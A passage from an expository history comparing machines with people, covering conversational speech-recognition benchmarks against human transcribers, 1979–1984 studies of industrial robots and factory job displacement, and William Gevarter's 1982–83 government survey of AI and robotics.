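The word error rate also treats every word as equally important. Leaving out "the" counts as much as leaving out "noon", although only the second mistake could make the folder late. ARPA avoided this problem by scoring requests. *What Do Humans Hear When Interacting?* (2025) raises it again for systems that hold conversations. In an experiment, 297 people listened selectively when they had to reply to a speaker, and what they wrote down afterwards differed from machine transcripts in the kinds of words it captured. The researchers therefore proposed weighting errors by part of speech, to reflect which words people attend to.

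### Human parity on the telephone

In 1997 Richard Lippmann compared machines with human listeners in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* and found that the machines performed much worse. The gap on one difficult test appeared to close less than twenty years later.

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested a Microsoft system on recorded telephone calls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had put the test together in 2000. One part, Switchboard, has pairs of strangers discussing a topic they have been given. The other, CallHome, has friends and relatives talking about whatever they like. Microsoft also measured the performance of professional transcribers:

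| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |

The system made about 0.98 times as many errors as the transcribers on Switchboard and 0.97 times as many on CallHome. In 1,000 words of Switchboard, the system would make 58 errors and the transcribers 59. Both made nearly twice as many errors on CallHome, so the kind of conversation affected the error rate far more than whether a person or a machine transcribed it.

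With margins this small, the claim depends on how well the transcribers did. IBM's researchers tested people again on the same two kinds of call for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Their transcribers did much better than Microsoft's, and IBM concluded that its own system had not reached human performance. Someone who replays a hard passage several times will presumably make fewer mistakes than someone working at normal commercial speed, and either could reasonably serve as the human baseline.

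Microsoft's *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) then examined the mistakes that people and the machine made. Both tended to make the same common errors, with one notable exception. The machine often confused "uh", which a speaker uses to hold the floor, with "uh-huh", which a listener uses to show agreement. People seldom did, probably because the two have such different uses in conversation.

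Xiong and colleagues reasonably claimed parity with their own transcribers on these recordings. Their result doesn't extend to noisy rooms, unfamiliar accents or several people talking at once, and later researchers have tested those conditions separately.

### Accents, noise and overlapping voices

Recognisers now do well on some accented speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) covers five systems and 24 speakers whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish or Vietnamese. On 2,400 sentences read aloud, the two best systems, Whisper and AssemblyAI, had match error rates of 0.054 and 0.056. The match error rate is similar to the word error rate but cannot exceed 1, because inserted words also count in the total. The researchers described these results as approaching human accuracy. But read sentences are an easy case, because speakers don't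 have to plan what to say and so hesitate less.

*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) found that four leading recognisers with similar scores on standard benchmarks performed very differently on eight sets of recordings, which included accented, noisy, spontaneous and impaired speech as well as speakers of different ages. The differences included how often the recognisers invented words that nobody had said. Invented words could be worse than missing ones for a robot taking spoken orders.

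For some speakers, the result of comparing a recogniser with human listeners depends heavily on which listeners are chosen. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns one Czech speaker with poor control of the speech muscles and a surgical opening in the windpipe. The researchers trained a recogniser for this person's voice and compared it with human listeners using the character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts letters.

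Eight strangers had an average character error rate of 1.182, so they made more errors than there were letters to transcribe. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 0.708, and the best of them reached 0.423, clearly beating the recogniser. That assistant knew roughly what the speaker was likely to say and was used to listening without seeing the speaker's face. A recogniser could therefore be far better than a stranger and still worse than the person the speaker relies on every day. The test included only one speaker and four assistants, so the size of the gap may not apply to anyone else.

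The conditions for human listeners also matter in tests with noise. For *Too Good to Be True* (2026), 20 people transcribed recordings that averaged 11 seconds. The researchers had mixed the recordings with noise and cleaned some of them up with software. In the noisiest mixtures, the noise had almost twice the power of the speech. Listeners could pause and replay the recordings, and they could mark a passage as incomprehensible instead of guessing. This is a fair test of how much a careful person can recover from a recording, but listeners would probably do worse in a noisy kitchen, where they couldn't replay what someone had just said.

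Speech recognisers still make many more errors when voices overlap. *MS-Bench* (2026) compares how seven systems handled different parts of the same recordings, which keeps the room and the equipment constant. Heavy overlap raised their word-level error rates by 27.2 to 38.6 percentage points. The systems often detected speech but attributed the words to the wrong person, and they confused similar voices more often than distinct ones.

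In *Who Spoke What When?* (2026), errors rose for every system as more people joined a conversation and talked over one another. One system, VibeVoice, often transcribed only the dominant voice and missed listeners' short responses. The most accurate system used several microphones and separated the voices before recognising the words, whereas a person in the conversation has only two ears but can also see who is speaking.

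People can follow one conversation in a crowded room, an ability called the cocktail party effect. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) proposes using it as a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from programs. Visitors would hear overlapping voices and have to pick out one. The proposal assumes too broadly that recognisers turn all the audio into a single text, since the systems in *MS-Bench* also try to label the speakers. *MS-Bench* and *Who Spoke What When?* measured only machines, so neither can show how large the human advantage is. *Perceptual Gaps* also acknowledges that the CAPTCHA might shut out some people, because listeners find overlapping speech harder to follow in a second language.

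## Studies of industrial robots and factory jobs, 1979 to 1984

By 1980, factories were using thousands of industrial robots, and many people feared for their jobs. To estimate how many jobs were at risk, researchers had to work out what robots could do, match those abilities to particular occupations, and judge how fast firms would buy the machines.

*The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) started from what robots could do, while *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983) started from how many robots firms were likely to buy, and the two studies reached very different estimates. Ayres and Miller worked at Carnegie Mellon University, where a programme for industrial firms helped pay for the research. Hunt and Hunt were economists at the W. E. Upjohn Institute in Michigan, and their study grew out of a request from state officials worried about the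 car industry.

### What a factory robot could do in 1980

Ayres and Miller listed what robots on the market could do next to what engineers still wanted. These are the main entries:

| | On sale in 1980 | Wanted for the future |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Returns to a position within 0.3 mm | Greater accuracy |
| Load | Up to 150 kg | – |
| Reliability | 400 hours between failures, on average | Finds its own faults |
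| Vision | Two-dimensional, in pure black and white | Three-dimensional, with greys and colour |
| Touch | Measures force and twisting | Feels surfaces |
| Movement | Six joints between base and gripper | Mobile bases, walking robots |
| Learning | Replays motions that an operator has taught it | Improves with experience |

In a factory running two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, a robot that breaks down every 400 hours would do so about once every five weeks, or ten times a year.

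No single robot had all the abilities in the middle column. The most accurate ones had only three or four joints, could carry very little and had a short reach, which suited them to assembling watches or cameras. Robots that could lift heavy loads were generally less precise. Few factories had installed any of the sensors in the table, and most robots then in use had no computer to interpret the signals.

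The table compares robots only with better robots, but Ayres and Miller also compared them with people in passing. They thought a robot took about as long as a person to complete one cycle of a typical job (a time ratio of about 1). However, they considered robot arms "far inferior to human arms" in speed, accuracy and versatility. A robot's advantage was that it could repeat the same motions all day without tiring.

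The main weakness of industrial robots in 1980 was that somebody had to specify the whole task in advance. Ayres and Miller gave the example of putting a nut on a screw. A child can do this when told to, but a robot also needed instructions for how to hold each piece and what path to follow to avoid hitting anything. If the screw was missing or lay at the wrong angle, the robot would usually carry on. Factories therefore used robots in structured environments, where the established jobs were spot welding, spray painting, and loading and unloading machines.

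### Picking a part from a bin

Many factory parts arrive jumbled together in a bin. Ayres and Miller called picking one out "trivially easy for humans" and extremely difficult for a robot.

To pick a part from a bin, a robot has to find one part among many identical, overlapping ones and work out its orientation in three dimensions. It then has to choose a place to grip that its fingers can reach without hitting the bin or the other parts. Finally, it has to check that it has picked up exactly one part and turn that part the right way round for the next machine. A black-and-white vision system could recognise the outline of a part lying alone on a contrasting surface, but in a bin the parts' outlines merge, and each part's outline changes with the viewing angle.

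James Albus, an engineer at the US National Bureau of Standards, reviewed the field in a paper for the Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982). The office, a research agency of the US Congress, had held the workshop in July 1981. Albus credited the University of Rhode Island with the first robot to pick randomly oriented parts out of a bin. Robots could therefore do this in the laboratory, but no factory manager could rely on them to do it. Factories instead had parts delivered in trays or on pallets, already facing the right way.

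Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, later generalized this kind of contrast, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard.

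Bin picking fits the paradox well, and so do the troubles of Edinburgh's robot Freddy with heaps of toy parts. The paradox is weaker as a general law, because people tend to remember the striking contrasts. It leaves out the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, and critics of the Fitts list complained of the same omission. The paradox also cannot be used to predict how long a particular skill will remain beyond machines.

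Bin picking was hard, but manufacturers now sell systems that use three-dimensional cameras to pick many kinds of rigid part. Warehouse work is harder because the goods vary widely and some are soft or slippery. In May 2025 Amazon announced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that takes goods from crowded fabric compartments and puts them away. By Amazon's own account, Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses, at speeds comparable to its employees', and people would deal with the rest.

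### Timing robots against people

Industrial engineers had long used tables of standard times to plan human work. The tables break a job into small motions, such as reaching, grasping and positioning, and give the time that a trained worker needs for each at a normal pace. In 1979 Richard Paul and Shimon Nof published a similar system for robots, so that an engineer could add up the times for both and compare them before buying anything. (Nof was also one of the engineers behind the 1982 survey of 282 robot models.)

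In 1980 Nof, Knight and Salvendy proposed a job and skills analysis, because the total time for a job doesn't show which parts of it suit a robot. The engineer lists the steps of the job and the skills each one needs, then compares these with the abilities of people and robots. This is useful because a robot may do nine steps well and fail at the tenth, and the firm then has to redesign that step or keep a worker there.

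Albus gave a simple example of how a robot could produce more than a person without working any faster. Arc welding is hot, dirty work in heavy protective clothing, and he estimated that a human welder typically keeps the torch on the metal no more than 30% of the time. A robot could keep it there about 90% of the time. If both weld at the same speed, the robot's advantage is:

output ratio = 90% ÷ 30% = 3

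Albus qualified this figure because the robot could not set up its own work and needed a human assistant. If the assistant works with one robot full time, one person and a robot replace three welders, and two jobs disappear instead of three.

Programming the robot also takes time, usually much longer than making the weld. Suppose, using invented figures, that a part needs one minute of welding and the robot needs eight hours of programming. A person takes 3.33 minutes per part and the robot takes 1.11, so the robot saves 2.22 minutes per part and must weld 216 parts to make up for the eight hours. The programming time hardly matters in a run of 10,000 parts, but in a run of 50 the person finishes first.

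This was a serious limitation, because Ayres and Miller's estimates imply that American manufacturers made nearly half of their output, by value added, in batches rather than by mass production. Hunt and Hunt observed that most robots repeated the same program in mass-production plants, even though robots were supposed to be ideal for batches because they could switch between products.

Robots had no clear advantage in assembly. Albus cited tests at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts, where researchers used a robot to assemble a car alternator. The robot was only marginally economical, even after they had optimised every phase of the task. Albus attributed this to the versatility of human workers, who learn new tasks quickly and have two hands, excellent eyesight and 58 separate ways of moving their joints, compared with six for the robots in Ayres and Miller's table.

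### From abilities to occupations

Ayres and Miller converted abilities into jobs by asking firms. In April 1981 they surveyed members of the Robot Institute of America, the industry's trade association. They described two kinds of robot. Level I robots were those already on the market, which mostly had no sensors. Level II robots would have basic vision or touch. For each of 32 occupations, firms estimated what percentage of the jobs each kind could do. Ayres and Miller then averaged the answers, giving different weights to firms of different sizes. The results for some of the occupations were:

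| Occupation | Level I: average | Level II: average | Level II: range of answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Production painters | 44% | 66% | 50–100% |
| Drill press operators | 30% | 65% | 60–75% |
| Welders and flame cutters | 27% | 49% | 10–90% |
| Electroplaters | 20% | 55% | 5–60% |
| Packagers | 16% | 41% | 2–70% |
| Inspectors | 13% | 35% | 5–60% |
| Assemblers | 10% | 30% | 20–50% |

The order is plausible because painting and welding were already established uses of robots, while inspection and assembly depend on sight and touch. Adding sensors triples the share for assembly.

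The percentages are much less certain. Only 16 firms answered this part of the survey, and not all gave a figure for every occupation. One firm thought Level II robots could do 10% of its welding jobs and another thought 90%. Both could be right, since welding identical car bodies is very different from repairing machinery. But an average of such answers depends heavily on which firms replied, and these firms already belonged to a robot association.

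Ayres and Miller multiplied the percentages by the number of workers in each occupation. In the metalworking industries, which included car, machinery and electrical factories, they concluded that Level I robots could replace nearly 500,000 of about 3 million workers in the most suitable occupations. With Level II robots, the total rose to about 1 million. They then extended the estimate to all manufacturing, which employed 8 million operatives, meaning semi-skilled and unskilled production workers:

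- Level I robots could replace about 1 million, or 12.5%
- Level II robots could replace about 3 million, or 37.5%

The second step is weaker. About 90% of robot users were in metalworking, so Ayres and Miller had very little evidence about food, textile or paper factories. Even so, their Level II share for manufacturing as a whole is slightly higher than their share for the best-suited metalworking jobs.

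Hunt and Hunt added the two figures and reported that 4 million jobs were at risk. This looks like a mistake, because Ayres and Miller clearly included the Level I jobs in the Level II total for metalworking. The figure for all manufacturing should therefore be 3 million.

### From possible to displaced

Ayres and Miller expected the change described by their totals to take at least twenty years. They thought it "conceivable" that more advanced robots would replace almost all operatives in manufacturing by 2025. American factories still employ millions of production workers.

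Hunt and Hunt objected that an estimate of what robots could theoretically do, with no date attached, was a poor guide for people planning training courses. They instead forecast how many robots American firms would own in 1990, for each industry and use, and then estimated how many jobs each robot would eliminate. They forecast that 50,000 to 100,000 robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, or about two jobs per robot.

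That ratio gives a rough check on the Carnegie Mellon figures. At two jobs per robot, replacing 1 million workers would take 500,000 robots, about 70 times as many as the United States had at the end of 1982. Replacing 3 million workers would take 1.5 million robots.

Several things could keep a firm from using a robot for work the robot could do, including how that work was divided among employees. If a robot can do half of what each of ten workers does, the firm can cut five jobs only if it can combine the remaining work into five full jobs. If the ten work in different buildings, it may not be able to cut any.

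Another was cost. Hunt and Hunt cited a study of the car industry for the US Department of Transportation, in which William Tanner and William Adolfson broke down the cost of a typical machine-tending robot. The robot cost $55,000, but conveyors, safety rails, installation, training and lost production brought the total to $125,000. On a welding line with twelve robots, the robots themselves made up only 34% of the $2.5 million cost. Cheaper robots would therefore reduce the total much less than buyers might hope. Firms also typically wanted their money back within two or three years.

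In another paper for the 1981 workshop, Paul Aron, an analyst at the American branch of the Japanese firm Daiwa Securities, compared robot prices with the cost of labor in Japan. In 1970, a robot that could repeat motions it had been taught cost 12 times as much as employing a worker for a year. By 1978 it cost less than 4 times as much, mainly because wages had tripled.

Hunt and Hunt also compared robots with an older technology, numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions. These tools came on the market in the mid-1950s, and by the early 1960s people thought they threatened machinists' jobs. After 25 years they made up only 3% to 4% of metal-cutting tools, and many small firms had never considered buying one.

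Hunt and Hunt's estimates of eliminated jobs included jobs that firms did not refill when someone left, so they don't measure how many workers would be dismissed. They expected robots to eliminate 27% to 37% of painting jobs and 15% to 20% of welding jobs in the car industry by 1990, but they thought normal turnover could absorb most of these losses. The people who lost out would be young workers looking for their first factory job. They also expected robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs, but over half of these would be for engineers and technicians, and few of the people whose jobs disappeared would be qualified for that work.

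Hunt and Hunt calculated that if output per worker kept rising by 2.1% a year and factories made no more goods than before, American manufacturing would need 4.6 million fewer workers by 1990. Robots would account for only about 2% to 4% of that reduction. But output usually grows, so most of those jobs would not disappear, and growth could also make up for most of the jobs that robots took over.

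### What counts as a robot

Comparisons between countries caused particular confusion, because Japan and the United States used different definitions. The Robot Institute of America defined a robot as a "reprogrammable multifunctional manipulator", which meant that users had to be able to change its motions. The Japanese definition also covered arms that a person operated directly and machines that could not easily change their sequence of movements. Aron estimated how many of each type were at work in Japan at the end of 1980:

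| Type | Number in Japan | A robot by the US definition? |
|---|---:|---|
| Manual manipulator, worked by a person | 8,790 | No |
| Fixed sequence | 56,460 | No |
| Variable sequence | 6,100 | Yes |
| Playback or numerically controlled | 3,460 | Yes |
| "Intelligent", with sight or touch | 1,690 | Yes |
| **Total by the Japanese definition** | **76,500** | |
| **Total by the US definition** | **11,250** | |

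Aron put the number of robots in the United States at 4,370. Japan therefore had 17 times as many or fewer than 3 times as many, depending on the definition of a robot. Nearly three-quarters of the Japanese total were fixed-sequence machines, which American manufacturers would have called ordinary automation.

Even with an agreed definition, the number of robots could be uncertain. The Japanese industry association did not separate fixed-sequence from variable-sequence machines before 1979, so Aron had to guess how many of the older ones were variable. His preferred guess gives about 7,500 robots in Japan at the end of 1979 by the US definition, and a higher guess that he rejected gives about 13,400.

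The American figures were not much more reliable. Ayres and Miller collected estimates from trade sources that put the number of US robots at 2,400 in 1977 and 1,600 in 1978, although the actual number surely did not fall by a third in a year. For the end of 1981, they gave nearly 5,500, while the Robot Institute of America gave 4,700.

None of these counts measures how much work the robots did. A sophisticated welding robot running two shifts counted as one robot, and so did a simple arm that moved one part a minute.

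### What Congress heard in 1984

Four congressional committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment for a fuller study of factory automation. For the resulting report, *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), staff read existing research, visited factories, held workshops with engineers and labour specialists, and commissioned 18 case studies, four on working conditions and 14 on education and training.

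The office treated robots as a small part of a group of technologies that also included computer-aided design, numerically controlled machine tools and systems that link several machines under one computer. This was sensible, because a firm that installs all of them at once cannot easily tell which one eliminated a job. The office also found that firms often saved more on materials and stock than on wages, and a count of replaced workers leaves out those savings.

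It considered robots well established only for spot welding, spray painting and some materials handling, much the same list as Ayres and Miller had given in 1981. Still, existing technology was good enough for most of the uses that firms might want in the near future. Few firms were using it, often because they had difficulty connecting machines from different makers, lacked money or skilled staff, or faced internal resistance.

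The office concluded that automation would not cause massive changes in national employment during the 1980s, although some regions and workers would suffer. It thought factories without production workers would remain a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years. Both cautious forecasts proved correct. In the long term, however, it thought the effect on the number and kind of jobs could be enormous. It also thought policymakers had neglected the effect on the remaining jobs, where the same equipment could give workers more varied tasks or leave them with less skill and closer supervision.

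### The forecasts for 1990

Most specialists expected the United States to have about 100,000 robots or more by 1990. Hunt and Hunt compared the main forecasts with their own:

| Forecaster | US robots in 1990 |
|---|---:|
| Joseph Engelberger, head of the robot maker Unimation | 150,000 |
| University of Michigan and Society of Manufacturing Engineers | 150,000 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 |
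| Paul Aron | 94,000–95,000 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 |
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 |

These forecasts were very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If a country starts with 6,800 robots and the number grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after eight years it has:

robots = 6,800 × (1 + *g*)^8

Growth of 30% a year gives 55,470 robots, and growth of 40% gives 100,354. Hunt and Hunt sensibly gave a range, because nobody could have known in 1982 which rate was right.

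Some popular predictions were far less realistic, including one of 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Hunt and Hunt pointed out that even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots, so the prediction implied ten technicians for each robot.

The more serious forecasts also relied on abilities that robots did not yet have. General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. It wanted 5,000 of them for assembly, where it had only 17. It planned to install three-quarters of the assembly robots after 1985, in effect counting on researchers to solve the assembly problem in time.

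Even Hunt and Hunt were probably too optimistic. To grow from 7,000 at the end of 1982 to 50,000, the bottom of their range, at the end of 1990, the number of robots would have had to rise by about 28% a year, with nearly 11,000 added in 1990 alone. The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* gives new orders of only 1,236 robots for the third quarter of 1990 and 672 for the same quarter of 1989, or roughly 5,000 and 2,700 a year. The total in 1990 was therefore almost certainly below 50,000.

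Sales in dollars were also far below forecast. Conigliaro had expected more than $2 billion in 1990. According to the Commerce Department, imports reached $181.4 million in 1989 and supplied at least 62.7% of the American market, so the whole market was worth at most about $290 million. American manufacturers did especially badly, with shipments falling by a third between 1984 and 1989. The department blamed early robots that were too complicated and had raised unrealistic hopes of higher productivity. It also said that American firms could still hire semi-skilled workers for less than a robot would cost, and that much of their older machinery did not work well with robots.

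The forecast for Japan was much more accurate. Aron had predicted in 1981 that Japanese firms would make 57,450 robots in 1990, by the US definition. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* reports that Japan installed more than 60,000 that year, its highest total of the decade. The two numbers may not cover the same machines, and Aron's included exports, but his forecast was close. Aron thought Japanese workers accepted robots because large firms guaranteed their jobs and retrained them. If he was right, forecasters needed to understand employment practices as well as robots.

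American firms eventually bought robots in large numbers. *Robotics industry had a record 2005*, an article in the trade magazine Assembly, gives an industry estimate of 158,000 robots in the United States. That is average growth of about 14.5% a year from 7,000 at the end of 1982. The number of numerically controlled machine tools had grown by about 15% a year between 1965 and 1981, so the comparison that Hunt and Hunt used as a warning was a better guide to the growth in robots than their own forecast. By 2017 North American factories had about 269,000 robots, according to Vision Systems Design's *Industrial robots in the United States on the rise*.

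The number of robots worldwide has grown more slowly than forecasters in the early 1980s expected for the United States, but the growth has lasted much longer. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) put the number at about 50,000 in 1982, excluding China and the Soviet bloc. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million in use at the end of 2024. That is about 93 times as many, or growth of about 11% a year. The true rate was slightly lower because the 1982 figure was incomplete.

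## The US government overview of AI and robotics, 1982 to 1983

William Gevarter, who worked at NASA headquarters, wrote a survey that tried to cover almost everything AI and robots could do. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, issued the volume on robotics in March 1982, and NASA issued the volume on AI in three parts in 1983. Gevarter wrote for engineering managers and research funders, who needed more than magazine articles but could not get an overall view from the technical literature. He described how each kind of system worked, listed who was building it, and forecast the next five to ten years or more.

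### One author and his sources

Gevarter worked alone, as Lighthill had ten years earlier, but he gave far fewer opinions of his own. He summarised published papers and books, reprinted tables from industry surveys, and quoted business magazines and investment reports. Specialists then reviewed parts of the text. Gevarter called the robotics volume an "imperfect snapshot in time", because new firms and products were appearing every month. He advised readers to treat its numbers as "indicative rather than authoritative".

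Another weakness of the numbers was that many came from people who made robots or advised investors. To show what a robot on the market could do, Gevarter reprinted a list by Joseph Engelberger, the head of Unimation. Analysts expected Unimation to have 32% of American robot sales in 1982. The list's figures for precision, load and reliability match those in Ayres and Miller's survey, but the two surveys may agree only because both relied on one manufacturer. The forecasts of American sales came from Laura Conigliaro, an analyst at the stockbroker Bache.

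These people knew the industry well, and nobody else had much of the information, but they had a commercial interest in making robots look good. The researchers whom Gevarter cited supplied most of his long lists of unsolved problems, and they had an interest in doing so because such lists help justify more research money.

The reviewers could have had interests too. Gevarter thanked nine people for their help with the applications part of the AI volume. Six worked for the Army, the Navy, NASA, the Bureau of Standards and SRI International. The other three worked for Speech Plus, a speech synthesizer maker, and he described its main product as "highly-intelligible" and state-of-the-art. He reported no listening test to support this praise, though it may have been deserved.

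Groups also differed on what robots needed most. In a 1980 survey, Japanese manufacturers reported 49 research projects on making robots faster and 19 on recognising objects. Participants in a 1979 American research workshop wanted 26% of the country's robotics research effort to go to vision. Gevarter thought the survey reflected short-term needs and the workshop's view was closer to long-term ones.

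Another NASA survey, *Decision-Making and Problem Solving Methods in Automation Technology* by Hankins, Pennington and Barker (1983), covered a narrower subject but used more kinds of sources. They read the literature, visited universities and government agencies, and drew on a conference. They had hoped to classify problem-solving methods by what each could do and how mature it was, but instead described some of the problems that programs could solve. One reason was that publications, which Gevarter also relied on, often left out the details of the methods.

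### Robots in 1982

Robot makers built arms to be as stiff as possible because a robot without outside sensors calculates the position of its hand from the angles of its joints, and the result is wrong if the arm bends. Stiff arms were usually heavy, so they needed powerful actuators (the devices that move the joints), and they moved more slowly and carried less than lighter arms could have.

Gevarter estimated that these actuators were about a tenth as efficient as human muscle. Hydraulic actuators were the most popular and very strong for their size, but they leaked. Electric motors were clean but weak for their weight, and compressed air was cheap but imprecise. Actuators also caused more trouble than any other part, although robots were working about 98% of the time. Engelberger claimed that robots ran for 400 hours between failures, which at that rate implies about eight hours of downtime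 per failure.

Most grippers could only open and close. The buyer usually had to provide one for each job, and hundreds of special designs existed, but nobody sold a general-purpose hand. Laboratories had gone a little further. Hankins and colleagues describe a robot hand at the University of Virginia with small needles that touched whatever it was holding. Each time the object slipped and bent a needle, the hand tightened its grip, until the slipping stopped. It could apply 11 levels of force.

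A robot could also be repeatable without being accurate. It could return within a fraction of a millimetre to a point that an operator had recorded by leading the arm there, but it might miss the same point by much more if a programmer gave it only the coordinates. Engineers therefore had trouble writing a program at a desk and running it on a robot without first teaching it the points by hand.

### Recognising a part by its silhouette

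A camera could correct some of these errors by showing the robot where a part was. But by mid-1982, American factories were using fewer than 50 sophisticated vision systems and about 1,000 simple line-scan systems, which inspected products one thin strip at a time. Gevarter gives no source for this estimate, but the large difference fits his description of the technology.

The sophisticated systems mostly recognised objects by their silhouettes. Many used methods from SRI International's Vision Module, which worked as follows:

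1. A camera measures the brightness of each pixel, or point in the image.
2. The system compares each brightness with a fixed threshold and turns the pixel black or white.
3. It scans the image line by line and records only where the colour changes. For a row of twelve pixels with black in positions 5 to 8, it needs to store only the changes at 5 and 9.
4. It compares each black segment with those on the line above. Overlapping segments belong to the same shape, or "blob". If one segment splits in two and the two later rejoin, the blob has a hole.
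5. It calculates the blob's area, perimeter, number of holes and other measurements.
6. It compares these measurements with those of parts it already knows and chooses the closest match.

A part's silhouette keeps nearly the same area, perimeter and number of holes when the part slides or turns on a flat surface, so the system could recognise the part in any of those positions. If the part could also rest on its side, the system needed separate training for that silhouette.

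An operator trained the system by showing it the same part several times. The system stored the average of each measurement and how much it varied. A simple way to find the closest match is to calculate a distance from each known part:

distance² = sum of ((measurement − average) ÷ standard deviation)²

Suppose that a new part has an area of 520 pixels and a perimeter of 100. In training, brackets had an average area of 500 with a standard deviation of 10, and an average perimeter of 96 with a standard deviation of 2. Cover plates averaged 540 and 103, with standard deviations of 40 and 2. (All these figures are invented.)

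- Bracket: (20 ÷ 10)² + (4 ÷ 2)² = 8
- Cover plate: (20 ÷ 40)² + (3 ÷ 2)² = 2.5

The system classifies the new part as a cover plate. The part's area is equally far from both averages, but the areas of cover plates varied more in training, so the system gives the difference from their average less weight.

The whole process took about a second, and a complete system cost $30,000 to $40,000. A large factory could afford one, although it could add more than half to the price of a $55,000 robot.

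### Why the lighting mattered

The weak point was the threshold in the second step. If a dark part has a brightness of 60, the conveyor belt has a brightness of 150 and the threshold is 100, the system separates the part from the belt correctly. But if the part casts a shadow that lowers the belt's brightness to 80, the system treats the shadow as part of the object. A bright reflection on the metal could look like a hole.

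Engineers solved this by controlling the light. Hankins and colleagues describe placing the part on a surface lit from behind, so that it looked dark against a bright background. This gave a clean outline but no information about markings or the shape of the upper surface.

General Motors' CONSIGHT system used a different arrangement. Two light sources projected lines that met as a single line across a conveyor belt. When a part passed through, its height shifted the light sideways, and a camera aimed at the original line recorded a gap. The system built up a silhouette from these gaps as the belt moved, and a robot then picked up the part. Because CONSIGHT detected height, it could have detected a grey part on a grey belt, but the parts still had to lie separately.

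In 1978 W. A. Perkins of General Motors reported a laboratory program that could identify engine parts even when other parts partly covered them. The program used 32 shades of grey instead of black and white. It reduced an image of about 65,000 pixels to about 50 curves made of straight lines and arcs, then compared these with stored outlines.

### Vision outside the factory

General-purpose vision, the ability to make sense of an unfamiliar scene in ordinary light, was much further away. Gevarter wrote that human vision was the only example of it. Even finding the edges of objects was unreliable, and researchers had not agreed on the best method.

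He picked out two American research projects that aimed at general vision. Users of ACRONYM, at Stanford University, gave it three-dimensional models of the objects they wanted to find. It predicted the outlines those objects would produce in an image and then searched for them. It could identify aeroplanes on a runway in aerial photographs, but could interpret only scenes with few objects. VISIONS, at the University of Massachusetts, used expectations about typical scenes, such as a house seen from the ground. It had crudely divided one house scene into its parts.

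Gevarter took his assessment of such systems largely from a 1982 review by Thomas Binford, who led the ACRONYM project. Binford concluded that the systems had a long way to go and credited ACRONYM with some progress towards generality. His general conclusion is easier to trust than his view of ACRONYM, because it also criticized his own work.

### Language in narrow settings

Language programs did best when users kept to one subject. Gevarter divided them into three types. The simplest looked for key words or patterns, or used basic logic to answer questions from stored facts. More advanced programs used an explicit model of their subject to interpret sentences in context. The most ambitious were also meant to infer what the speaker believed and wanted. He judged that only the simplest type was robust and efficient.

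A narrow subject removes many of the ambiguities in ordinary language. "Fly" can mean an insect, a fishing hook or a ball hit high in the air. A program that answers questions about a fishing-tackle shop can reasonably assume it means the hook, but a program that covers any subject has to work out which meaning is intended.

One commercial product, INTELLECT, let employees question a company database in ordinary English instead of a computer language. It cost $50,000, and its maker had sold several hundred copies. Adapting it to a new database took about two weeks.

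Machine translation had also improved in narrow settings since Lighthill called it the most notorious disappointment in AI. A Canadian system translated weather bulletins between English and French well enough that only 20% of its sentences needed minor rewording before publication. Weather bulletins are unusually easy to translate because they use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence.

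Other researchers had programs that skimmed short newspaper stories about disasters. These programs also relied on standard patterns, since such stories usually give the place, the cause and the number of victims.

### Expert systems and planning

Gevarter called expert systems probably the "hottest" topic in AI. These programs kept their specialist knowledge, often written as if-then rules, separate from the part that applied it to a case. MYCIN, for example, diagnosed bacterial infections by starting from each possible infection and working backwards through its rules to see whether the patient's history and test results supported it.

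The computer manufacturer DEC used R1 to choose and arrange the components in customers' orders. R1 had about 1,200 rules covering roughly 500 components and was reportedly saving the company $20 million a year. It broke each order into a fixed series of smaller tasks and finished each one before starting the next, so it didn't have to search through every possible arrangement.

Gevarter listed dozens of expert systems, but only five were in regular use on difficult problems. Each new system took about five person-years to build. Most could be run only by specialists in the technology, and they could give wrong answers to questions just outside their subject. INTERNIST was unusually broad, with 500 possible diagnoses, but it contained little information about how diseases cause symptoms.

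Planning programs chose a series of actions to reach a goal. In one design that Gevarter described, the program retrieved an old plan or made a new one, simulated the result, and checked whether the plan would interfere with its other goals. It then chose the best plan and started again when the situation changed. Early planners contained little knowledge of their subjects and failed on complex real problems. Researchers added more specialist knowledge, and the difference between planners and expert systems largely disappeared. One such program, DEVISER, planned spacecraft flybys of planets for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

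### Comparisons with people

Gevarter and the people he quoted usually compared machines with humans in words rather than numbers. James Albus, the Bureau of Standards engineer, thought robots could not yet compete with human assembly workers on small batches. Hankins and colleagues called it "only a dream" for a robot to see the three-dimensional world as people do. Both judgements were reasonable, but neither provides a baseline for measuring progress.

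The overview contained few numbers, mostly about speed or physical efficiency. They included the comparison of actuators with muscle, Albus's welding estimate and the speeds of speech recognisers.

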